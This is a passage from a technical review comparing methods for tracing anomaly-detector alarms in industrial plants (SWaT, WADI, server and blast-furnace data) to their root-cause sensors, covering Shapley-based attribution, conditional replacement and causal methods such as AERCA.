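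The decline fits the idea that long contexts are harder to match. A window of 200 steps has 10,200 readings, which the autoencoder would have to compress into eight numbers if its latent space stayed the same size. UMAP loses less. But a longer window also includes more time before the attack, so the fault is a smaller part of the input, which could hurt any attribution method. Testing ShaTS at the same lengths would show whether longer windows hurt conditioning more than marginal replacement.

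Explaining one SWaT window took about 22 seconds with ShaTS and with both conditional versions, and just under 19 seconds with KernelSHAP. That is surprisingly slow for a method that needs only 153 detector runs to rank the sensors, so the time may include the map of when the fault began, which needs thousands of runs. Franco de la Peña and colleagues found that ShaTS usually took less than a second, but they used shorter windows and a different detector. Twenty-two seconds is acceptable for explaining an occasional alarm, but too slow for producing a new explanation every second.

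### Servers and a blast furnace

The second public dataset, the Multi-Source Distributed System data (MSDS), comes from a group of cloud servers running OpenStack, into which the dataset's creators introduced known faults. Mishra and colleagues used ten of its measurements over 29,268 time steps. Ten variables make an easier test than SWaT's 51, although Mishra and colleagues call the data high-dimensional. With only ten variables to rank, top-10 recall is 1 for every method.

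Top-3 recall was 0.311 for KernelSHAP, 0.915 for ShaTS, 0.948 for the autoencoder version and 0.956 for the UMAP version. A random order would get 0.3, so KernelSHAP was again near chance. The conditional versions missed 4% to 5% of the affected variables and ShaTS missed 8.5%. The reduction is real, but these three scores are too close to 1 for top-3 recall to separate good methods well. Top-5 recall was 0.986 for ShaTS and 1 for both conditional versions.

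The blast-furnace study is closer to industrial practice and much harder to assess. Paul Wurth, an engineering company in Luxembourg, supplied two million observations from more than 100 sensors. Mishra and colleagues added six types of fault to single sensors and correlated groups: spikes, constant shifts, noise, slow drifts, readings stuck at a limit, and dropouts. They say the method consistently found the altered sensors, and that process engineers confirmed it had picked the right group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they evaluated.

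The study reports no recall figures and no results from a marginal method, and its data are private. The engineers judged the heatmaps after seeing them, which is a more lenient test than naming the cause beforehand. Because the faults and the affected sensors were known, the study would have been well suited to comparing marginal and conditional replacement for each type of fault. The benefit of conditioning should differ by fault type, since a spike often stands out by itself, while a small shift or a slow drift may be visible only in relation to other sensors.

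### Conditions that favour conditioning

In Takeishi and Kawahara's results with the mixture of normal distributions, much depends on whether the faulty reading looks odd by itself. For this detector, one can rank features by how unlikely each value is on its own. The table compares the reciprocal ranks from this simple check with those from the two versions of KernelSHAP.

| Data | Each feature alone | Cluster centres | Nearest neighbours |
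|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Breast tumours | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Network attacks | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Lymph nodes | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Musk molecules | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Heart rhythms | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

In the musk data, the disturbed values were almost never the most unusual ones by themselves, so the simple check nearly always failed. Using neighbours identified them most of the time. In the breast-tumour and network data, the simple check worked well, and using neighbours helped little or not at all.

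A plant also needs enough normal data to supply close matches. The musk and heart-rhythm data both have more than 150 features, but the musk detector had 2,294 normal records and the heart-rhythm detector only 256. Neighbours scored 0.92 on the first and 0.48 on the second. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best. But with the autoencoder, ranking by own error beat neighbours on the heart-rhythm and lymph-node data, which have the fewest training records apart from the tumour data. The tumour data has only nine features, which makes matching easier. The poor results with long windows on SWaT also fit this explanation.

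For conditioning to help, most of the other sensors should be healthy. Going by the recall figures, at least 12 of the 36 SWaT attacks had more than one labelled target, compared with ten in the classification by Goh and colleagues. The autoencoder version's top-3 recall averaged 0.28 on these 12 attacks and 0.67 on the rest. The gap was much smaller for the UMAP version, at 0.44 against 0.50. Several targets are harder to fit into a list of three with any method, so without the same breakdown for ShaTS, one can't tell whether attacks on several points hurt conditioning more than they hurt marginal replacement.

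The evidence for conditioning is therefore strongest for a single moderate fault that is hard to see in one sensor's readings, in a plant with a long log of normal operation and short detection windows. Even then, engineers should first check whether ranking the sensors by their own errors does just as well, since that takes almost no work.

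## Whether the top-ranked sensor is the cause

The SWaT experiments count a ranking as right when an attacked component comes near the top. But the sensor that contributes most to the anomaly score isn't always the cause. "Root cause" can have at least three meanings:

- the component that failed or that someone manipulated
- the sensor whose readings raise the score
- the event that started the trouble, such as a false command or a worn seal

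The event usually has no column in the plant's log, so a ranking of sensors can't include it. The first two can be the same, but a plant's controllers often make them different.

### How a control loop moves the deviation

In this example, a pump draws 2 m³ of water an hour from a tank. A controller adjusts the inlet valve to hold the level reading at 600 mm, and each percent of valve opening lets in 0.04 m³ an hour. The table shows what the log would contain after the controller has responded to various faults. All the numbers are invented.

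| Fault | Valve opening (%) | Flow reading (m³/h) | Level reading (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2 | 600 |
| Flow meter reads half the true flow | 50 | 1 | 600 |
| Valve half clogged | 100 | 2 | 600 |
| Tank leaks 1 m³/h | 75 | 3 | 600 |
| Level gauge reads 100 mm too low | 50 | 2 | 600 |
| Valve stuck wide open | 100 | 4 | 900 and rising |

When the flow meter is faulty or the valve is clogged, the odd reading comes from the component that failed. The leak causes odd readings from the valve and the flow meter, which both work. The faulty level gauge leaves no odd reading, because the controller fills the tank until the gauge reads 600 again. An alarm during the filling would point to the valve and the flow meter.

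The stuck valve is the most awkward case for conditional replacement. Its position matches the flow because water really is running. A normal valve would also be wide open at a flow of 4, so replacing the valve's reading changes nothing and its attribution is about zero. In normal operation, though, the valve is wide open only when the tank is low. Conditional replacement gives the level gauge a low reading, which makes the window look normal, so the alarm is attributed to the gauge. Marginal replacement doesn't solve this, because most of its draws pair a half-open valve with full flow, which is also abnormal.

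### The valve attack that pointed to a level sensor

The first attack on SWaT manipulated MV-101, the inlet valve of the raw-water tank. Franco de la Peña and colleagues found that ShaTS ranked the tank's level sensor, LIT-101, first with 31.4% of the attribution and the flow meter FIT-101 second with 13.8%. The valve wasn't in the top three. ShaTS gave 60.1% to the right stage of the plant, so an operator would still have gone to the right place.

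Their per-attack results suggest this is a general difficulty with actuators. In all nine detected attacks that involved only sensors, ShaTS ranked an attacked sensor first. In the 12 that involved a pump, valve or other actuator, it ranked an attacked component first only four times, and in two of those the component was a sensor attacked at the same time. One miss was unavoidable because the attack targeted valve MV-504, which isn't among the 51 recorded sensors and actuators.

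ShaTS uses marginal replacement, so these counts don't show how well conditional replacement would do. The stuck-valve example suggests conditional replacement could make the same mistake.

### Attribution at the alarm and at the start of the attack

Fung and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale in 2024, with eight attribution methods and five detectors. Their 47 attacks on SWaT and WADI involved 67 separate manipulations, and the simulated chemical plant added another 89. (The simulated set they released has 286, including extra tests with stealthier attacks.)

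Two of the detectors were statistical models that treat each sensor separately. Ranking by raw error put the manipulated component first in only 8% of detected cases for one and 18% for the other. When the rest of the plant responds to an attack, such a model cannot identify the response as consistent with the false reading.

Fung and colleagues first screened the eight attribution methods on artificial inputs, where a shift in one sensor was the only source of error, and kept the best three for the main comparison. These were SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA. Saliency maps multiply each reading by the rate at which the error changes with it, while LEMNA perturbs the input at random and fits a simple local model to the results. The screening eliminated a method that replaces a sensor's readings with their normal average, which is a simple form of marginal replacement. None of the eight methods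 conditions on the other sensors.

The table gives the manipulated component's average position as a share of all components (lower is better). The three figures in each cell are for the three neural detectors, a convolutional network and two recurrent ones (GRU and LSTM).

| Method | Window ending at the alarm | Window starting with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187, 0.141, 0.171 | 0.164, 0.146, 0.177 |
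| Saliency map | 0.257, 0.221, 0.248 | 0.164, 0.150, 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224, 0.193, 0.214 | 0.167, 0.139, 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246, 0.242, 0.236 | 0.112, 0.083, 0.107 |

LEMNA gains most from the better timing. In a plant with 51 components, its average rank with the convolutional network would improve from about 13th to about 6th. But operators don't know when an attack began, so they can't choose that timing when the alarm goes off.

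Attribution can suffer when an alarm comes too early as well as when it comes too late. The convolutional network detected 52 of its 103 manipulations within 50 seconds, when most of the 50-step window still came from before the attack. It detected another 41 after at least 100 seconds, by which time the plant had reacted. Fung and colleagues stress both problems, but early alarms had the worse attributions in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and neural detector. For LEMNA with the convolutional network, the average position was 0.388 for early alarms and 0.096 for late ones. The early and late alarms came from different attacks, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

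Gradual attacks are even harder to trace to the right sensor. In five simulated cases, making a false reading drift to its target instead of jumping there delayed the convolutional network's alarm from 200 to 1,232 seconds on average. The attacked sensor's average position in LEMNA's ranking went from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than in a random order.

Attribution can also be useful without an alarm. When the window started with the attack, LEMNA's average position for attacks that the convolutional network missed was 0.106, about the same as for attacks it detected. The average position for raw error on the missed attacks was 0.334. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest going back over stored data after an incident and trying several windows.

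### On-off actuators and combined rankings

Pumps and valves that are either on or off were the hardest components to find. When the window was at the start of the attack, LEMNA's average position was about 0.08 for sensors and 0.03 for actuators with continuous settings, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for on-off actuators. Fung and colleagues think this is probably because the methods treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale.

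The type of plant may also matter. In the chemical plant, the simulated manipulations all shift a continuous value, while SWaT's valves are on-off devices. Attacks on several components at once, on which LEMNA also performed poorly, occur only in the water data.

Raw error was better for sensors, and the other methods were better for continuous actuators, so Fung and colleagues combined them. Their ensemble adds the normalised scores from raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA. For actuators, it gives the last two more weight, and it did best when they had 1.5 to 3.25 times the weight of raw error. The ensemble had a better average position than any single method at most time steps, even when the start of the attack was unknown. It worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

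A follow-up study found that these results depend heavily on the plant. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) averaged attributions over the 50 steps after each alarm. None of the methods it tested ranked the manipulated component first in more than 7% of cases on SWaT, but SHAP did so in 71% of the single-component attacks on WADI.

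Their own method fits a local model with a term for every pair of components. For SWaT attacks on several components, it ranked a manipulated component first in 25% of cases, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA. However, the detector caught only eight such attacks, and across all SWaT attacks the method ranked manipulated components lower on average than SHAP did.

Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate how useful such rankings would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of ten components that omits the true one 40% of the time scored 1.57, and one that omits it 5% of the time scored 4.29. Several respondents would use the list as a starting point for tests, or read it alongside the control system's logs, which might show the event behind the fault when the sensor readings alone can't.

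### Failures that conditional replacement could repair

Conditional replacement would always set an on-off actuator to a real state, because it draws the state from a similar normal window. Replacing the state with the average would set a valve that is open half the time to half open, which never happens. But when the flow already indicates the valve's position, the draw will usually match the valve's current state, in which case the method assigns the valve no blame.

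Some of the trouble with early alarms comes from how Fung and colleagues applied the methods. Their detectors forecast each reading from the previous 50, and the methods explain the forecast using only those 50. At the first moment of an attack, the false reading is the one being forecast, so it isn't among the inputs. A method that also replaces a sensor's newest reading would avoid this, whether it draws the replacement from the marginal or the conditional distribution.

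Conditional replacement can't correct for a late alarm, because by then the readings it conditions on are abnormal too. Replacement methods also can't identify a component that the plant doesn't record. No one has run conditional replacement on Fung and colleagues' full set of attacks, so how much it would improve their results is unknown.

### Predicting each sensor from its causes

Causal methods look for the place where a disturbance entered the system. The main example is AERCA, from Han, Absar and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series*. It models each sensor's reading as a function of all the sensors' past readings plus a term of its own:

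$$x_t^{(j)} = f^{(j)}(\text{past readings}) + u_t^{(j)}$$

The term $u$ stands for everything outside the recorded system that affects sensor $j$. AERCA defines a root cause as a sensor, at a particular time, whose $u$ has been disturbed from outside.

Han and colleagues train an encoder on normal data to calculate $u$, the gap between the actual reading and the one predicted from past readings. A decoder rebuilds the readings from the $u$ values, and a penalty pushes these values towards independence. After an alarm, the method scores each sensor by how many standard deviations its $u$ is from its normal mean. It needs no causal graph in advance, because the encoder's weights show which past readings help to predict which sensor. This is Granger causality, in which one series is a cause of another if its past values improve the forecast of the other.

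This method gives the right answer for the stuck valve. At a level of 900, the controller should have shut the valve, so the valve's position is far from its forecast. The flow is normal for an open valve, and the level rises normally for that flow, so only the valve has an unusual $u$. When the tank leaks, the level rises less than expected from the inflow, so the method identifies the tank.

The example assumes that the encoder has learned the controller's rule. If it has mostly learned that a valve stays where it was a moment ago, it will forecast a stuck valve correctly, and the valve will look normal after the first step.

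Granger causality also requires that the data include every common cause, which fails if a valve is unrecorded. It requires that no sensor affect another within the same time step, which fails if a flow responds to its valve within one sampling interval. Han and colleagues warn that not every attack counts as an outside disturbance in their sense. A causal definition also doesn't guarantee a better ranking. In Mishra and colleagues' tests on SWaT, AERCA had lower recall than conditional replacement.

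Other methods begin with a graph that engineers supply. *EasyRCA*, the method in *Root Cause Identification for Collective Anomalies in Time Series* (2023), tests whether any effect in the graph has changed. It estimates each effect by regression, once on the anomalous data and ten times on different stretches of normal data, and checks whether the estimate from the anomalous data is an outlier. For the half-clogged valve, the effect of each percent of opening on the flow would have dropped from 0.04 to 0.02.

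### False readings and physical faults

Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026) point out in *MATERO-RCA* that AERCA and similar methods assume a disturbance spreads through the plant in the normal way. A disturbance from a physical fault does, but one from a false reading may not. For example, a model may have learned to predict the pressure at the bottom of a tank from the level reading. If an attacker raises that reading by 500 mm, the model predicts a higher pressure. The measured pressure stays the same because the actual water level hasn't changed, so the pressure sensor looks disturbed too.

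Their method looks for the smallest set of root causes whose repair would end the alarm and restore the normal relations in a given causal graph. It considers each suspect both as a false reading, where the repair may change only that component's readings, and as a physical fault, where the repair may also change readings further down the chain. For the stuck valve, repairing a physical fault moves the valve and lets the flow and level follow, so a single root cause explains the whole window.

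Replacing one sensor at a time suits a broken or falsified instrument, but it can't undo a physical fault whose effects have spread to other sensors. Tao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated and real industrial data, though they note that the data may not always be enough to tell which kind of fault occurred.

*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) builds a graph of delayed effects into the detector, so the same model raises the alarm and traces its cause.

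### Why conditioning doesn't give direction

Conditional replacement predicts a sensor from all the others, including those that it affects. This is why the stuck valve's reading could look normal given the flow. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, describe the same problem in conditional Shapley values. In their example, a second variable is the sum of the first and an independent term. If the first variable and the independent term are both uniform between 0 and 1, learning that the second variable is 0.8 lowers the expected value of the first from 0.5 to 0.4. Conditional Shapley values credit the second variable with the effect of that change, although it does not affect the first.

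More data wouldn't show whether the top-ranked sensor is the cause, because opposite causal arrangements can produce the same conditional distributions. For example, a pump's speed sets the flow in a pipe, while a turbine flow meter spins at a speed set by the flow. If speed and flow have the same joint distribution in both cases, conditional replacement gives the same attributions, even though stopping the pump stops the flow and cutting the meter's signal doesn't.

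Intervening on the plant differs from the intervention in the dispute over value functions, where an analyst only overwrites a number that the detector receives. So marginal replacement doesn't reveal the plant's causes either.

Sun and colleagues address this by assigning credit to the arrows of a known causal graph without loops. A control loop does not fit such a graph, since the level affects the valve, the valve affects the flow and the flow affects the level. Treating each sensor at each time step as a separate variable removes the loop but makes the graph much larger.

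### Structural attribution for SWaT

*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) models SWaT as an undirected graph that connects related components, based on the plant's layout and control logic. An energy function over the graph is low for normal states and high for abnormal ones. A component's basic score is the rate at which the energy changes with that component's reading or, for an on-off device, the change in energy when its state flips. Further scores describe a component's effect over many possible states and its interactions with its neighbours.

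The basic score is the same for both components in a single pair. If the energy is $(a-b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the scaled readings of a valve and a flow meter, both components score $2|a-b|$, and only their links to other components can make their scores differ.

Evangelatos and colleagues call the scores causal in places, but they state that the method doesn't recover the direction of cause and effect. An engineer has to work that out from the control logic and the order of events. In the paper's main scenario, an attacker fixes a tank's level reading at a low value, so the controller leaves the inflow pump on and the drain valve shut until the tank overflows. At any one moment, those three readings are the same as they would be if the tank really were low, so the evidence of an attack has to come from other sensors or from how long the state lasts.

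They report that the top-ranked component is almost always a true cause once the model includes enough of SWaT's variables. They compare their method with GNNExplainer, which explains the predictions of graph neural networks and hardly ever ranked a true cause first. GNNExplainer is a weak baseline for fault finding. The results are also hard to reconcile, because as they add variables, the accuracy of the top rank rises from low to perfect while a measure of the whole ranking gets worse. A comparison with raw error on the same attacks would better show whether the method helps an operator.
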